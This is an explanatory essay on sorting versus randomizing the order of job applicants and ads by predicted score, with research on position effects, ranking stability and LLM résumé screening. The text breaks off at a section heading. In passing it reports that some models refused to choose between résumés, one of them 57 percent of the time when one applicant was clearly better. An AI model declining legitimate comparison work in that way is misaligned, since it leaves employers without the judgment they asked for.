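# Randomized rankings in place of a fixed sort for applicants and ads ordered by predicted scores

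## Why platforms sort by predicted score

Hiring sites and search engines can't put every applicant or ad at the top of the page, so they usually estimate a score for each one and list them from highest to lowest. Several computer scientists argue that platforms should instead use randomized ranking, which draws the order by chance, with probabilities that reflect how good each item is likely to be. They argue this because the scores are uncertain and a strict order can turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in attention. However, sorting became the default for good reasons, including a theorem that supports it.

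### From observations to an order

A recruiter with one afternoon to review 200 job applications will read some closely and never reach others. A search page has room for only a few ads above its ordinary results, however many advertisers want to be there. Someone has to decide what goes first. The *principal* is whoever decides, whether the hiring site, the employer or the ad platform. A *candidate* is any person or ad the principal ranks.

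The order should reflect the candidates' *merit*. For an applicant this is usually later performance in the job, and for an ad it is often whether the user clicks. The principal cannot observe merit when choosing the order. *Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions* (Devic, Korolova and colleagues, 2024) points out that an employer generally learns how suitable someone was only after they have worked in the job for months or years. Until then the employer has indirect evidence, such as grades and references.

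Devic and colleagues divide ranking into steps. In their example, an employer ranks three students for interviews using each student's grade average, coding ability and work history. A machine-learning model turns each record into probabilities that the student is irrelevant, suitable or extremely relevant. A ranking function then converts those probabilities into an order, or into several orders, each with its own probability. The dispute about randomization concerns only this last step, so two decision-makers could use the same data and model and still disagree about whether to randomize.

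The *predicted score* is the model's estimate of merit. If a candidate can only be suitable or unsuitable, or an ad can only get a click or no click, the score is a probability. With more classes, the principal must first decide what each class is worth, and that decision can change the ranking. Suppose one candidate is certain to be suitable, while another has a 40 percent chance of being extremely relevant and a 60 percent chance of being irrelevant. If a suitable candidate is worth 1, an extremely relevant one 2 and an irrelevant one 0, the second candidate has an expected value of 0.8 and ranks below the first. If an extremely relevant candidate is worth 3 instead, the second candidate's expected value rises to 1.2 and the order flips.

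A *fixed sort* lists the candidates by decreasing predicted score and gives the same order every time. Rastogi and Joachims (2024) call it "by far the most common way of computing a ranking" in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*. A *randomized ranking* is a probability distribution over orders, from which the principal draws one order to show.

Take three applicants, Ana, Ben and Cleo. The model gives Ana a probability of 0.6 of being suitable, Ben 0.5 and Cleo 0.3. These chances are independent, so learning that Ana is suitable would leave Ben's chance unchanged. A fixed sort always shows Ana, Ben, Cleo. A principal could instead show that order 70 percent of the time and put Ben ahead of Ana the other 30 percent. (These percentages are arbitrary and serve only to illustrate the definitions.) The *rank-probability table* lists each candidate's chance of landing in each position:

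| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position weight | 1 | 0.63 | 0.5 | |
| Ana | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.889 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.741 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each candidate's row of probabilities sums to 1 because the candidate must get exactly one position, and each position's column sums to 1 because it holds exactly one candidate. The table for a fixed sort contains only ones and zeros.

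A *position weight* measures how much attention a position gets, or how much value it has to the principal. A candidate's *exposure* is the position weight that the candidate can expect to receive. Ana's exposure in the table is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.63, or 0.889. Under the fixed sort, Ana's exposure would be 1 and Ben's would be 0.63. The three candidates' exposures add up to 2.13, the sum of the weights, in both cases, so a randomized ranking can only move exposure from one candidate to another.

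The weights 1, 0.63 and 0.5 come from the formula 1/log₂(1 + k) for position k, a common choice among researchers who evaluate search engines. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) lists it with other common choices, including 1/k, which falls faster and gives 1, 0.5 and 0.33, and a formula that gives the top K positions equal weight and later positions zero. These formulas are conventions, and how fast attention actually falls has to be measured.

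### How attention falls with position

Click counts at each position are a misleading measure of how much position matters, because platforms put the better candidates at the top, and people would click on those more often wherever they appeared. To separate the effect of position from the effect of quality, researchers need lists whose order is unrelated to quality.

Between November 2012 and June 2013, the travel site Expedia showed some of its users hotels in random order. Ursu analysed 166,036 hotel searches from this data in a doctoral dissertation, about a third of them with random lists. On the random lists, a hotel in one of the top five positions was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than a comparable hotel in position 21 or below. The advantage was 2.7 points for positions 6 to 10 and 0.8 points for positions 16 to 20. These differences are big for this setting because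 users click on few of the hotels they see. *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings* (Greminger, 2022) reports 1.14 clicks per search across 51,510 random lists from the same data. The lists averaged 26 hotels, so users clicked on about one in every 23 hotels displayed.

Ursu found that a hotel's position on the random lists affected whether users looked at it, but made no detectable difference to whether they booked it once they had clicked. On lists sorted by Expedia's own algorithm, bookings per click were lower for hotels further down, as one would expect if the algorithm put the better hotels first. In the journal version, *The Power of Rankings* (2018), Ursu estimated the average position effect at $1.92 and noted that studies without random lists had produced higher estimates.

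Expedia often put an ad for an unnamed, discounted hotel in fifth place, which pushed the fifth-ranked hotel into position 6. That hotel's click rate then fell by about 2 percentage points, although its rank among the hotels had not changed. Ursu concludes that people click less further down the list more because getting there takes effort than because they believe lower hotels are worse. Expedia released only searches with at least one click and included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking, so the absolute rates are unreliable, but comparisons between positions on the random lists should still hold.

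The drop can be much steeper for search ads. Simonov and Hill (2018), in *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search*, studied 586,762 Bing searches for brand names, on which competitors often advertise too. The data came from 2017, when Bing shuffled the ads on a small fraction of its traffic for its own business purposes. They estimated that a competitor's ad was 24 percent as likely to get a click in second position as in first, and 8 percent as likely in fourth. The brand's own link still got 54 percent of its first-position clicks when it was in fifth position, presumably because most of these users wanted that link and went down the page to find it.

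Because Bing did not design the shuffle as an experiment, Simonov and Hill had to reconstruct which ads each page would otherwise have shown before they could compare pages fairly. They still found that a competitor in the top paid slot took 6 to 9 percent of the brand's traffic. The 2021 journal version of *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search* describes the data as quasi-experimental.

Some of the clicks at the top are worth little. In the 2018 version, 42.6 percent of the people who clicked on a competitor's ad when competitors held the top slot were back on Bing within 30 seconds, compared with about 6 percent of those who clicked on the brand's own link. Agarwal, Hosanagar and Smith found a related pattern in *Location, Location, Location* (2011), a field experiment with one online retailer's search ads. Ads lower on the list got fewer clicks, but a larger share of those clicks led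 to a purchase, perhaps because the top slot also attracts people who are only browsing. Lower slots also cost less, so the retailer made higher profits there. The rising purchase rate differs from the flat pattern on Expedia, and one retailer's campaign is weak evidence about ads in general. Still, it suggests that a position can be worth a different amount to an ad platform that earns money per click than to an advertiser who wants sales.

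Hiring is a harder test, since an employer has far more at stake than a person choosing a link and might read past the top of the list. *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run on a large online marketplace for freelance work in September and October 2021. One of the researchers works for the marketplace and writes under a pen name. Workers could bid for one of three places at the top of an employer's list of applicants, and the platform randomly assigned 106,788 employers to groups. One group saw the ordinary list regardless of the bids, while another saw the winning bidders at the top, with no label showing they had paid.

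Even in the group with the ordinary list, applicants who bid were twice as likely to get the job as applicants who did not. The bidders were stronger or better matched to begin with, so a simple comparison would have overstated the effect of higher placement. After adjusting for this difference, Filippas and colleagues estimate that higher placement alone raised an applicant's chance of an interview by 20.3 percent and the chance of a hire by 32.5 percent, or about one percentage point. The estimate applies to people who chose to bid, and the platform's algorithm may have ranked many of them fairly high already. Moving an applicant up from the bottom of a long list could have a larger effect.

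As on Expedia, a higher position seems to have helped mainly by getting people looked at. Filippas and colleagues report that paying for a top place raised an applicant's chance of being interviewed, but not the chance of being hired once interviewed. This explanation doesn't fit the results exactly, since the percentage rise was larger for hires than for interviews.

The order of a list decides who gets considered mostly on crowded postings, where employers run out of attention before they reach everyone. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, find that the average buyer of online freelance work considers only 18 workers before deciding, and that early applicants have the best chance of being among them. On the marketplace that Filippas and colleagues studied, half of all postings drew 13 applications or fewer, so an employer willing to consider 18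 could have considered everyone, but one posting drew 2,243.

### When software reads every application

Scarce attention remains a problem in hiring even though a language model can read 2,000 applications about as easily as 20. The language model's output is another estimate of merit, because reading an application cannot reveal how someone will perform in a job they have not started. It improves or replaces the existing scoring model, but the employer still has to use the scores to decide whom to meet.

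Interviews look like the next bottleneck. In the freelance experiment, changing who ranked at the top of the list changed who got interviews and jobs, but Filippas and colleagues found no detectable change in the total number of interviews or hires. The median posting led to a single hire. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment took place in 2021, before generative AI was common in recruiting, and it measured people reading lists. Still, automating the reading doesn't by itself give managers more time or create more openings.

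Applications have become easier to write as well as to read. Filippas and colleagues describe how generative AI lets people produce cover letters and tailored résumés with almost no effort, and apply for jobs they do not fit. To get an interview, applicants then have to compete with hundreds or thousands of others who all seem well qualified. If applications increase and interviews do not, a smaller share of applicants will get an interview.

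Screening software would change the shape of the position weights. A recruiter's attention fades gradually down a list, but if software reads every application and the employer interviews the top four, the first four positions have equal weight and the fifth has none. The order within the top four then makes no difference, and the ranking matters only for candidates near the cut-off. Rastogi and Joachims describe a similar choice at a selective college with 12,000 applicants for 500 places. The college can look at every file briefly and accept more errors, or use a ranking to focus careful review on the more promising files. An automated screener makes the brief look easier and perhaps better, but the capacity for careful review is still limited.

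### Why sorting maximizes the principal's utility

The classic argument for sorting by predicted score is Robertson's *Probability Ranking Principle* from 1977. As Singh and colleagues summarize it, a search engine serves its users best when it ranks documents by their expected relevance. The same argument applies to ranking applicants or ads for a principal when only some of them will get attention.

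It starts from a measure of how well an order serves the principal. Singh and colleagues follow standard practice and multiply the weight of each position by the merit of the candidate who stands there, then add up the results:

U = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here wₖ is the weight of position k and vₖ is the merit of the candidate in that position. The principal does not know the merits, so it can only maximize the expected value of U. Because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, the principal can replace each merit with its predicted score, even if the merits are correlated.

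Now suppose that an order has two candidates the wrong way round. The upper position has weight a and holds a candidate with score p. The lower position has weight b, which is no larger than a, and holds a candidate with a higher score q. Together they contribute ap + bq. If the principal swaps them, they contribute aq + bp. The swap changes the total by

(aq + bp) − (ap + bq) = (a − b)(q − p).

Neither factor is negative, so the swap cannot lower the principal's utility, and it raises it whenever the two positions differ in weight.

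For the three applicants, the order Cleo, Ben, Ana has an expected utility of 1 × 0.3 + 0.63 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.915. Swapping Cleo and Ben adds 0.37 × 0.2, for a total of 0.989. Moving Ana past Cleo adds 0.13 × 0.3, for a total of 1.028. Moving Ana past Ben adds 0.37 × 0.1 and produces the fixed sort, Ana, Ben, Cleo, with a total of 1.065. Swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order turns any starting order into the fixed sort and never reduces utility, so no order has a higher expected utility than the sort. A randomized ranking can't have a higher one either, because its expected utility is an average over the orders it mixes, and an average never exceeds the largest number in it.

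The proof requires only that the weights not increase down the list, so the principal need not know how quickly they fall. Rastogi and Joachims state the result without weights, saying that the sort maximizes the expected number of suitable candidates seen, wherever the reader stops. A recruiter who reads two applications will see 1.1 suitable people on average if they are Ana's and Ben's, and 0.9 if they are Ana's and Cleo's. The scores need not be accurate probabilities either, as long as they put the applicants in the right order. A model that gave Ana, Ben and Cleo 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would produce the same list.

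One strong assumption in the formula for U is that a position multiplies every candidate's merit by the same number. Goldman and Rao (2015), in *Experiments as Instruments*, tested this with experiments at a major search engine and strongly rejected it. The effect of position differed by up to 100 percent between types of ad. On searches for a brand, competitors gained much more from a high position than the brand itself did, which agrees with the Bing results.

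When position affects candidates differently, swapping two of them helps if the one moving up gains more than the other loses. For example, a famous advertiser might get clicks from 10 percent of users in either of two slots, while an obscure one gets 6 percent in the first slot and 2 percent in the second. If no user clicks both ads, the page gets clicks from 12 users in 100 with the famous advertiser on top and 16 with the obscure one on top. Sorting by click rate would put the wrong ad first. On Expedia, by contrast, Greminger found that hotels with attractive features, such as a low price or more stars, gain more from a high position. Moving down one place reduced the click rate by about 0.08 percentage points for a hotel near the bottom of the range of attractiveness and by more than three times that for one near the top. This strengthens the case for putting the best hotels first, at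 least if the goal is clicks. The effect of position also depends on the design of the page. *Whole Page Optimization* (Metrikov, Diaz and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomized experiment at a major search engine in which images among the results made ad clicks fall less steeply with position.

Adding up merits also assumes that each candidate's value doesn't depend on the other candidates. A recruiter with one vacancy may care more about finding at least one suitable person than about finding many. If the applicants' chances of being suitable are independent, the sort still does well. Reading Ana's and Ben's applications gives an 80 percent chance of seeing at least one suitable applicant, compared with 72 percent for Ana's and Cleo's. But suppose that Ana and Ben have the same background, and Ben would be suitable only if Ana is. Ben's application then adds nothing to the 60 percent chance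 from Ana's alone, and the recruiter should read Cleo's second. Search engines face the same problem when the top results repeat each other, and researchers have developed separate methods for diversifying them.

The proof assumes a single ranking decision and scores that do not depend on the ranking rule. Real platforms rank repeatedly, learn from the clicks and hires that their lists produce, and deal with people who adjust their behaviour to the rule. Ad platforms usually sort by a score that also includes the advertiser's bid, so the rule affects what advertisers offer to pay.

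U measures only what the principal gains from the ranking. It leaves out Cleo's interest in having somebody read the application and Ben's interest in being treated much like Ana, whose score is only slightly higher. Singh and colleagues accept that sorting is best for the principal under common assumptions, but they object to it because they consider it unfair to the candidates. A principal who values fairness itself, or must follow a law that requires it, is maximizing something other than U, so the theorem no longer shows that sorting is the best choice.

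### Speed, repeatability and ease of defence

Platforms also have practical reasons to sort, such as speed. A computer can sort thousands of scores in a few milliseconds, while some randomized methods take far more work. Devic and colleagues give an exact way to compute the rank-probability table for the method they favour, but its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of candidates, so 1,000 applicants would take on the order of a trillion steps. A platform that needs only one order to show can usually draw it without computing the table, which makes speed a weaker argument for sorting than these numbers suggest.

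Repeatability matters more in daily use. A recruiter who reopens a sorted list finds the same people in the same places, and two colleagues who discuss "the third applicant" mean the same person. An engineer investigating a complaint can run the model again and reproduce what the employer saw. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often want this property, but they also prove that it makes a ranking unstable when predictions shift slightly. A platform that randomizes can keep much of the convenience by drawing a random order once and storing it, though this requires keeping more records.

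A sorted list is also easier to defend. An employer can tell a rejected applicant that the people it interviewed had higher scores, and can show an auditor those scores. With a randomized ranking, the employer may have to explain that it interviewed someone with a lower score partly by chance. The first explanation sounds better, even if the scores differed by 0.01 and the model could not reliably tell the two applicants apart.

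## What a fixed sort does with near-equal scores

A fixed sort uses the order of the scores and ignores the distances between them. If a model gives Ana a 0.501 probability of being suitable and Ben 0.499, Ana goes first, just as she would with 0.9 and 0.1. With position weights of 1 and 0.63, she gets 59 percent more exposure than Ben in both cases. Retraining the model can also reverse the order of a close pair. If Ana's score falls by 0.2 percentage points and Ben's rises by the same amount, Ben goes first and gets the extra exposure, although neither applicant has changed.

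Devic and colleagues turn this complaint into two requirements for a ranking rule, anonymity and stability. They prove that no deterministic rule is anonymous, and that the only stable deterministic rules ignore the predictions.

### Anonymity and stability

A ranking rule r takes a matrix of predictions, P, and returns a rank-probability table, r(P). The matrix has a row for each candidate and a column for each class, such as "unsuitable" and "suitable". A rule has *anonymity* if permuting the predictions permutes the ranks in the same way. If Ana and Ben exchange predictions, they must also exchange their chances of landing in each position, so the order of the rows in the file cannot affect anyone's chances.

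*Stability* limits how much the table may change when the predictions change. A rule is γ-stable if, for any two prediction matrices P and P′ of the same size,

largest change in any entry of the table ≤ γ × (sum of all changes in the predicted probabilities).

A smaller γ means a more stable rule. Suppose Ana's probability of being suitable rises from 0.50 to 0.51. Her probability of being unsuitable falls by 0.01, so the two changes add up to 0.02. Under a 1-stable rule, nobody's chance of landing in any position can then change by more than 2 percentage points. Devic and colleagues want this property because predictions always contain some noise, whether from randomized training or from mistakes in the data.

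Anonymity and 1-stability together protect people with similar predictions from very different treatment. A fixed sort gives Ana, at 0.501, a 100 percent chance of first place and Ben, at 0.499, none. Suppose instead that a ranking has both properties, and that Ana and Ben exchange predictions. Four probabilities change by 0.002 each, for a sum of 0.008. By anonymity, Ana now has the chances Ben had before. By 1-stability, those differ from her old chances by at most 0.008. Ana's and Ben's original chances of getting any given position were therefore within 0.8 percentage points of each other.

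### Why a fixed order cannot be stable

A deterministic rule cannot satisfy anonymity, as one example shows. Suppose that Ana and Ben both have a predicted probability of 0.5. The rule has to put one of them first, and since their predictions are identical, it can choose only by their place in the file. If it picks the first row, which is Ana's, Ana comes first. If we then swap the two rows, the matrix doesn't change, so the rule returns the same order of rows and Ben comes first. This violates anonymity, which requires each person to keep the same chances because their predictions haven't changed.

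This half of the result matters little in practice when scores have many decimal places, because exact ties are rare. It matters more when a language model scores applicants in whole numbers from 0 to 100 and a dozen of them get 85. The platform then has to break the tie by something other than the score, such as the time of application.

The result about stability applies even without ties. Take any deterministic rule that does not always return the same order. There must be two prediction matrices, P and P′, for which it returns different orders. Connect them by a straight line:

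Q(β) = (1 − β)P + βP′, with β running from 0 to 1.

Every point on the line is a valid set of predictions, because a weighted average of probabilities is also a probability. Now look at the midpoint. The two ends have different orders, so the order at the midpoint must differ from at least one of them. Keep the half of the line between the midpoint and that end, and repeat. Each step halves the distance, and the two ends still have different orders. After 20 steps they are about a millionth of the original distance apart. (Devic and colleagues locate the jump slightly differently, by looking for the place on the line where the order first changes.)

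The tables for two different fixed orders differ by 1 in at least one entry, so for the rule to be γ-stable, γ times the distance between the predictions must be at least 1. Repeated halving makes that distance as small as we like, so the condition eventually fails for every γ. The only deterministic rule that is γ-stable is one that returns the same order whatever the predictions are, which is useless for ranking.

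Devic and colleagues illustrate the failure with two people, one with a predicted probability of ½ + ε of being suitable and the other with ½ − ε. If they exchange predictions, each of the four probabilities in the matrix changes by 2ε, for a total of 8ε, and the sort reverses their order however small ε is. With ε = 0.001, the predictions change by 0.008 in total and the table changes by 1, so γ would have to be at least 125. With ε = 0.0001, it would have to be at least 1,250.

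The proof assumes that predictions can vary continuously. If a platform rounds every probability to the nearest whole percent, the smallest possible change in the matrix is 0.02, so every rule is 50-stable. That guarantee is very weak, because a one-point change in one score can still reverse the order.

Randomization allows much smaller values. Devic and colleagues prove that uncertainty-aware ranking, which places each candidate in position k with the probability that the candidate has the k-th highest merit, is anonymous and 1-stable. It puts Ana first 50.1 percent of the time when the scores are 0.501 and 0.499, and 90 percent of the time when they are 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the two close scores lowers Ana's chance of going first from 50.1 to 49.9 percent.

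### Retraining the same model

To see how much this matters with real predictions, Devic and colleagues trained 30 small neural networks to predict from California census records whether a person had a job, and another 30 to predict from student records whether a student would drop out, stay enrolled or graduate. They grouped each set into 15 pairs. The networks in a pair had the same random starting settings and training data, so they differed only because of noise in the training procedure. For each pair, the researchers drew 10 lists of 30 people and ranked each list with both networks.

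| Average over 150 lists per dataset | Census | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes in predicted probabilities | 0.971 | 0.653 |
| Largest change in the table, fixed sort | 0.947 | 0.680 |
| Largest change in the table, uncertainty-aware ranking | 0.011 | 0.012 |

Retraining moved the census predictions by only about 1.6 percentage points per person, but it changed the order of about 142 of the 150 lists. This count follows from the average of 0.947, because the largest change in a fixed sort's table is either 0 or 1 for any one list. For the students, retraining changed the order of about 102 lists. These changes are unsurprising because neighbours among 30 probabilities between 0 and 1 are at most 3.4 points apart on average, and many will be closer.

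The comparison may make sorting look worse than it is. Swapping the people in positions 17 and 18 counts as a change of 1, the same as reversing the whole list, and Devic and colleagues do not report how far people moved. The changes under uncertainty-aware ranking are also larger than they look. With each position's probability split among 30 people, the average entry in the table is about 0.033, so a change of 0.011 is a third of a typical entry. Somebody's chance of coming first might rise from 3.3 to 4.4 percent, which is still a modest change.

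An employer could not have seen any of this from the accuracy of the census networks, which were all right about 75 to 80 percent of the time. Two models that each misclassify 23 percent of people can disagree about as many as 46 percent if they make their mistakes on different people. An employer has no good reason to prefer one of two equally accurate models, yet the choice determines which of two close applicants ranks higher.

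Language models disagree about applicants too. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three OpenAI models reached different final judgments on 39 percent of the résumés they assessed. Some of that disagreement may come from differences in quality between the models. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all the other's relevant qualifications and some extra ones. Only about an eighth of the errors were made by more than half of the models, so an applicant whom one model misjudges will often do better with another.

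### Language models that score the same résumé differently

A language model can put the same inputs in a different order when asked again, even if nobody has retrained or replaced it. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) had 13 versions of popular chatbots rate the same résumés three times, in a fresh session each time. Most were fairly consistent. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, three versions scored at least 0.9, most of the others scored between 0.75 and 0.9, and two scored below 0.5.

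However, the résumés in that test came in three types of very different quality, which professional recruiters had scored 76, 55 and 33 on average. A chatbot could rate these consistently and still put applicants who deserve a 76 and a 75 in an inconsistent order. Castleman and colleagues found that close pairs are harder. When the better applicant had three extra qualifications, GPT-5 picked that applicant in 98 to 99 percent of pairs. When the better applicant had only one, it did so in 83 to 90 percent, although most of its errors were refusals to choose rather than wrong choices.

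Changing the wording of the question adds to the variation. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a test of social bias rather than hiring, measures this effect separately from the variation between identical runs. The models changed their answer in 6.3 percent of cases when given the same prompt three times, and in an average of 10.5 percent when given three equivalent wordings. Some of what looks like sensitivity to wording is therefore ordinary variation between runs. Many individual answers changed with the wording, but the overall ranking of the models changed little. This may be why Castleman and colleagues got similar overall results with three different prompts. A model can be just as accurate under a new prompt and still lead an employer to interview different people.

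The layout and style of a résumé can also affect its score. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote 102 fictional candidate profiles and presented each in five ways, keeping the skills and experience the same. For example, they turned bullet points into paragraphs or plain prose into AI-polished prose. Six small open models scored each résumé separately. Changing the presentation altered between 29 and 46 percent of the comparisons between two candidates, depending on the model.

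Those percentages overstate the share of true reversals because they include cases in which a tie became a preference or a preference became a tie. The models were also small, and Chen and Xiao describe their statistical evidence as pilot-scale. Two simple keyword-matching methods changed only 4 to 5 percent of comparisons, but that stability is of little use because they put the stronger candidate ahead less than half of the time.

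When a model reads several résumés together, their order in the prompt can affect which one it prefers. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four recent open models on pairs of résumés with known differences in qualifications. All four favoured the résumé they read second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger résumé less than half of the time when it came first. With four résumés in the prompt, the strongest did best when it came last. By contrast, *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open models and found that, when forced to choose between two versions of a résumé, they mostly picked the one they read first.

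A model's overall ranking quality can hide this problem. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models that score text passages for a search engine. Their ranking quality differed by at most 0.01 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers shuffled the passages and kept those that scored above a cut-off, the selections overlapped by an average of 0.66 for the least stable model and 0.84 for the most stable. An employer who interviews everyone above a certain score uses a model in the same way, although the study tested passages rather than applicants.

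### Whether randomizing makes the outcome less arbitrary

Stability in Devic and colleagues' sense is a property of the table of chances, but an applicant experiences only the order that the principal draws from it. Two draws from the same table can differ much more than two fixed sorts. Suppose Ana is at 0.9 and Ben is at 0.1. Ordinary retraining will almost never reverse their order in a fixed sort. Under uncertainty-aware ranking, Ben goes first 10 percent of the time, so two draws put the pair in different orders 18 percent of the time.

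The difference is larger over a whole list. Suppose the applicants' probabilities of being suitable are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the principal draws each order by simulating who turns out to be suitable and breaking ties at random, two draws will put 42 percent of pairs in opposite orders on average. For two completely random orders, the average would be 50 percent. If retraining moves each score by 1.6 points, as in the census experiment, two fixed sorts will differ on roughly 3 percent of pairs at most. The 42 percent figure is high partly because merit has only two values, "suitable" and "unsuitable", which produces many ties, but finer grades would not eliminate a gap of this size.

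Devic and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming that people care only about their chances of landing in each position. The assumption fits ads better than applicants. An ad that appears on a million pages gets each position about as often as the table specifies, so a stable table gives it stable exposure, but a person who applies for a job once gets only one position, drawn at random.

Supporters of randomization can reply that chance already decides close calls under a fixed sort. If Ana ranks above Ben only because of noise in training, she got her place by chance, and nobody set the odds. She also stays ahead of him until the model is retrained, at every employer that uses it. With a randomized ranking, the principal sets the odds by a stated rule, and an auditor can check whether they match the predictions.

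This argument works well when Ana and Ben score 0.501 and 0.499. It is weaker at 0.9 and 0.1, where training noise would not have changed the order and a randomized ranking introduces chance. A rule for two candidates can be stable with less randomness if it sorts them whenever their scores differ by more than 5 percentage points. Within that margin, the higher scorer's chance of going first falls steadily to one half as the gap narrows to zero. This rule is 5-stable, which is far better than any fixed sort can guarantee, and it never puts Ben first when he scores 0.1 and Ana scores 0.9. The retraining problem therefore supports randomizing close calls, but giving Ben a chance against a much higher score has to be justified by uncertainty about merit.

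### Averaging models and reporting ties

A principal could instead reduce the noise by training many models and sorting by their average score. If the models' errors are independent, averaging 16 of them cuts the random movement to a quarter, or from 1.6 points to 0.4 in the census example. Fewer pairs would then change places after retraining, but some still would, because the average is also a prediction and the halving argument applies to any deterministic rule that uses it. If the principal averaged so many models that Ana always scored 0.501 and Ben 0.499, the order would be repeatable, but the evidence for putting Ana first would be no stronger.

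Averaging scores from several language models requires that a given score mean the same thing for each model. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's "shortlist" decisions from its "reject" decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100, depending on the model. The models' errors also need to differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models from the same company tend to make similar errors when they score résumés, so averaging their scores removes less noise. If all the models give higher scores to a certain layout, averaging doesn't remove that bias.

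To remove the effect of input order, a principal can score the same candidates in several orders and average the results, but ten orders take ten times as much computation. Frohmann and colleagues instead trained models with a penalty for giving a candidate different scores in different orders. One pass through such a model produced more consistent selections than averaging ten passes through an ordinary one. The training reduced the dependence on order but did not eliminate it.

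Another option is to tell the employer which differences are too small to matter. Campbell and Moskovitch (2026), in *Local Stability of Rankings*, propose a method for finding "dense regions", groups of items so similar that small changes in the data would reorder them. In their invented ranking of computer science departments, the leader would fall to third place with four fewer publications in one field, but would need to lose 17 to fall to fourth. The top three are therefore nearly tied, with a real gap below them. A student who knows this can choose among the three by location or course offerings.

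Some language models can already report ties. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties in their comparisons of résumé versions, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94 percent of the time, and an apparent difference in how often the models selected applicants from different ethnic groups disappeared. Castleman and colleagues found that most of the models they tested chose arbitrarily in more than 10 percent of equally qualified pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose in at least 98 percent. Some models decline to choose too often. Llama 3.3 70B did so 57 percent of the time on real résumés that the researchers had altered to make one applicant better.

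Reporting ties can prompt the employer to look for more evidence, which a random draw does not do. But a tiny change in score can move someone into or out of a tie group. The page also has to list the tied applicants in some order, and the one at the top will probably get more attention. If five applicants are tied and the employer has time to interview only two, the choice will be arbitrary or random unless more evidence is available.

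## Ranking by sampled merit

Randomizing close calls makes a ranking stable, but it doesn't settle how often a candidate with a clearly lower score should go first. Singh and colleagues introduced uncertainty-aware ranking, under which each candidate should go first exactly as often as that candidate is likely to have the highest merit. Ranking candidates this way takes only a few lines of code, but it is harder to decide what counts as merit and how uncertain the predictions are.

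### From an axiom to a rule

Singh and colleagues start from the common view that a principal should not treat a candidate better than one with more merit. They extend it to cases where the principal is unsure who has more merit. If A's merit equals or exceeds B's with probability at least ρ, the principal should treat A at least as well as B with probability at least ρ. This is an axiom stating what they take fairness to require, so they do not prove it. When the principal knows everyone's merit, it reduces to the common view.

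The probabilities come from a *posterior distribution*, which describes the principal's beliefs about all the candidates' merits after seeing the evidence. Singh and colleagues give the example of two products with average ratings of 3.9 and 3.8 stars, based on ten reviews each. Suppose that individual reviews vary with a standard deviation of one star and that the principal has no other information. The first product then has about a 59 percent chance of being better, so it should go first about 59 percent of the time. With 1,000 reviews each, the figure would be about 99 percent. A rule based only on the gap between two scores would treat both cases alike.

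The posterior covers all the candidates jointly because their errors can be related. Students who took the same class, for example, may all have inflated grades. Suppose Ana's estimated merit is 72 and Ben's is 70, each with a standard error of 5. If the errors are independent, the probability that Ana is better is 0.61. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, most of the error cancels when the principal compares the two, and the probability rises to 0.81.

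For a list of any length, Singh and colleagues call a randomized ranking *φ-fair* if

p(x,1) + p(x,2) + … + p(x,k) ≥ φ × (probability that x is among the k best by merit)

for every candidate x and every k. Here p(x,j) is the chance that the ranking puts x in position j. With φ = 1, every candidate reaches the top k at least as often as they belong there. With φ = 0, the principal can do anything, and values in between let it give up some fairness for more utility.

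To get a 1-fair ranking, the principal draws one set of merits from the posterior, sorts the candidates by the drawn merits and shows that order. This procedure, *merit sampling*, is the basis of uncertainty-aware ranking. Singh and colleagues call it Thompson sampling, after a method for learning which uncertain options work best. The drawn merits have the same distribution as the principal's beliefs about the real ones, so if Cleo has a 21 percent chance of being the best applicant, she comes first in 21 percent of draws.

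Every 1-fair ranking has the same rank-probability table. Exactly k candidates occupy the top k positions, so the candidates' chances of reaching them add up to k, as do their probabilities of belonging there. In a 1-fair ranking, each candidate's chance must be at least its probability of belonging. Since the totals are equal, each candidate's chance must equal that probability. This holds for every k. A candidate's chance of landing in position k is therefore also fixed, because it is the chance of reaching the top k minus the chance of reaching the top k − 1. As a result, a principal that must be 1-fair cannot shift any exposure towards the candidates it prefers.

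Different randomized rankings can share that table. Suppose three applicants are equally promising, and the principal chooses with equal probability among the orders Ana-Ben-Cleo, Ben-Cleo-Ana and Cleo-Ana-Ben. Each applicant gets each position a third of the time, so the ranking is 1-fair. Yet Ana is ahead of Ben in two of the three orders, which violates the original axiom about pairs because each is equally likely to be better. Merit sampling avoids this problem because it chooses each complete order with the probability that it is the true order of merit.

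Singh and colleagues consider a fairness definition based on pairs of candidates equally valid, but they prefer the one based on the top k because it makes the best compromise between fairness and utility easier to compute. For ten candidates, the top-k version uses a table of 100 entries, one for each candidate and position. The only methods they know for the pairwise version need a variable for each of the 3.6 million possible orders.

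### The table for three applicants

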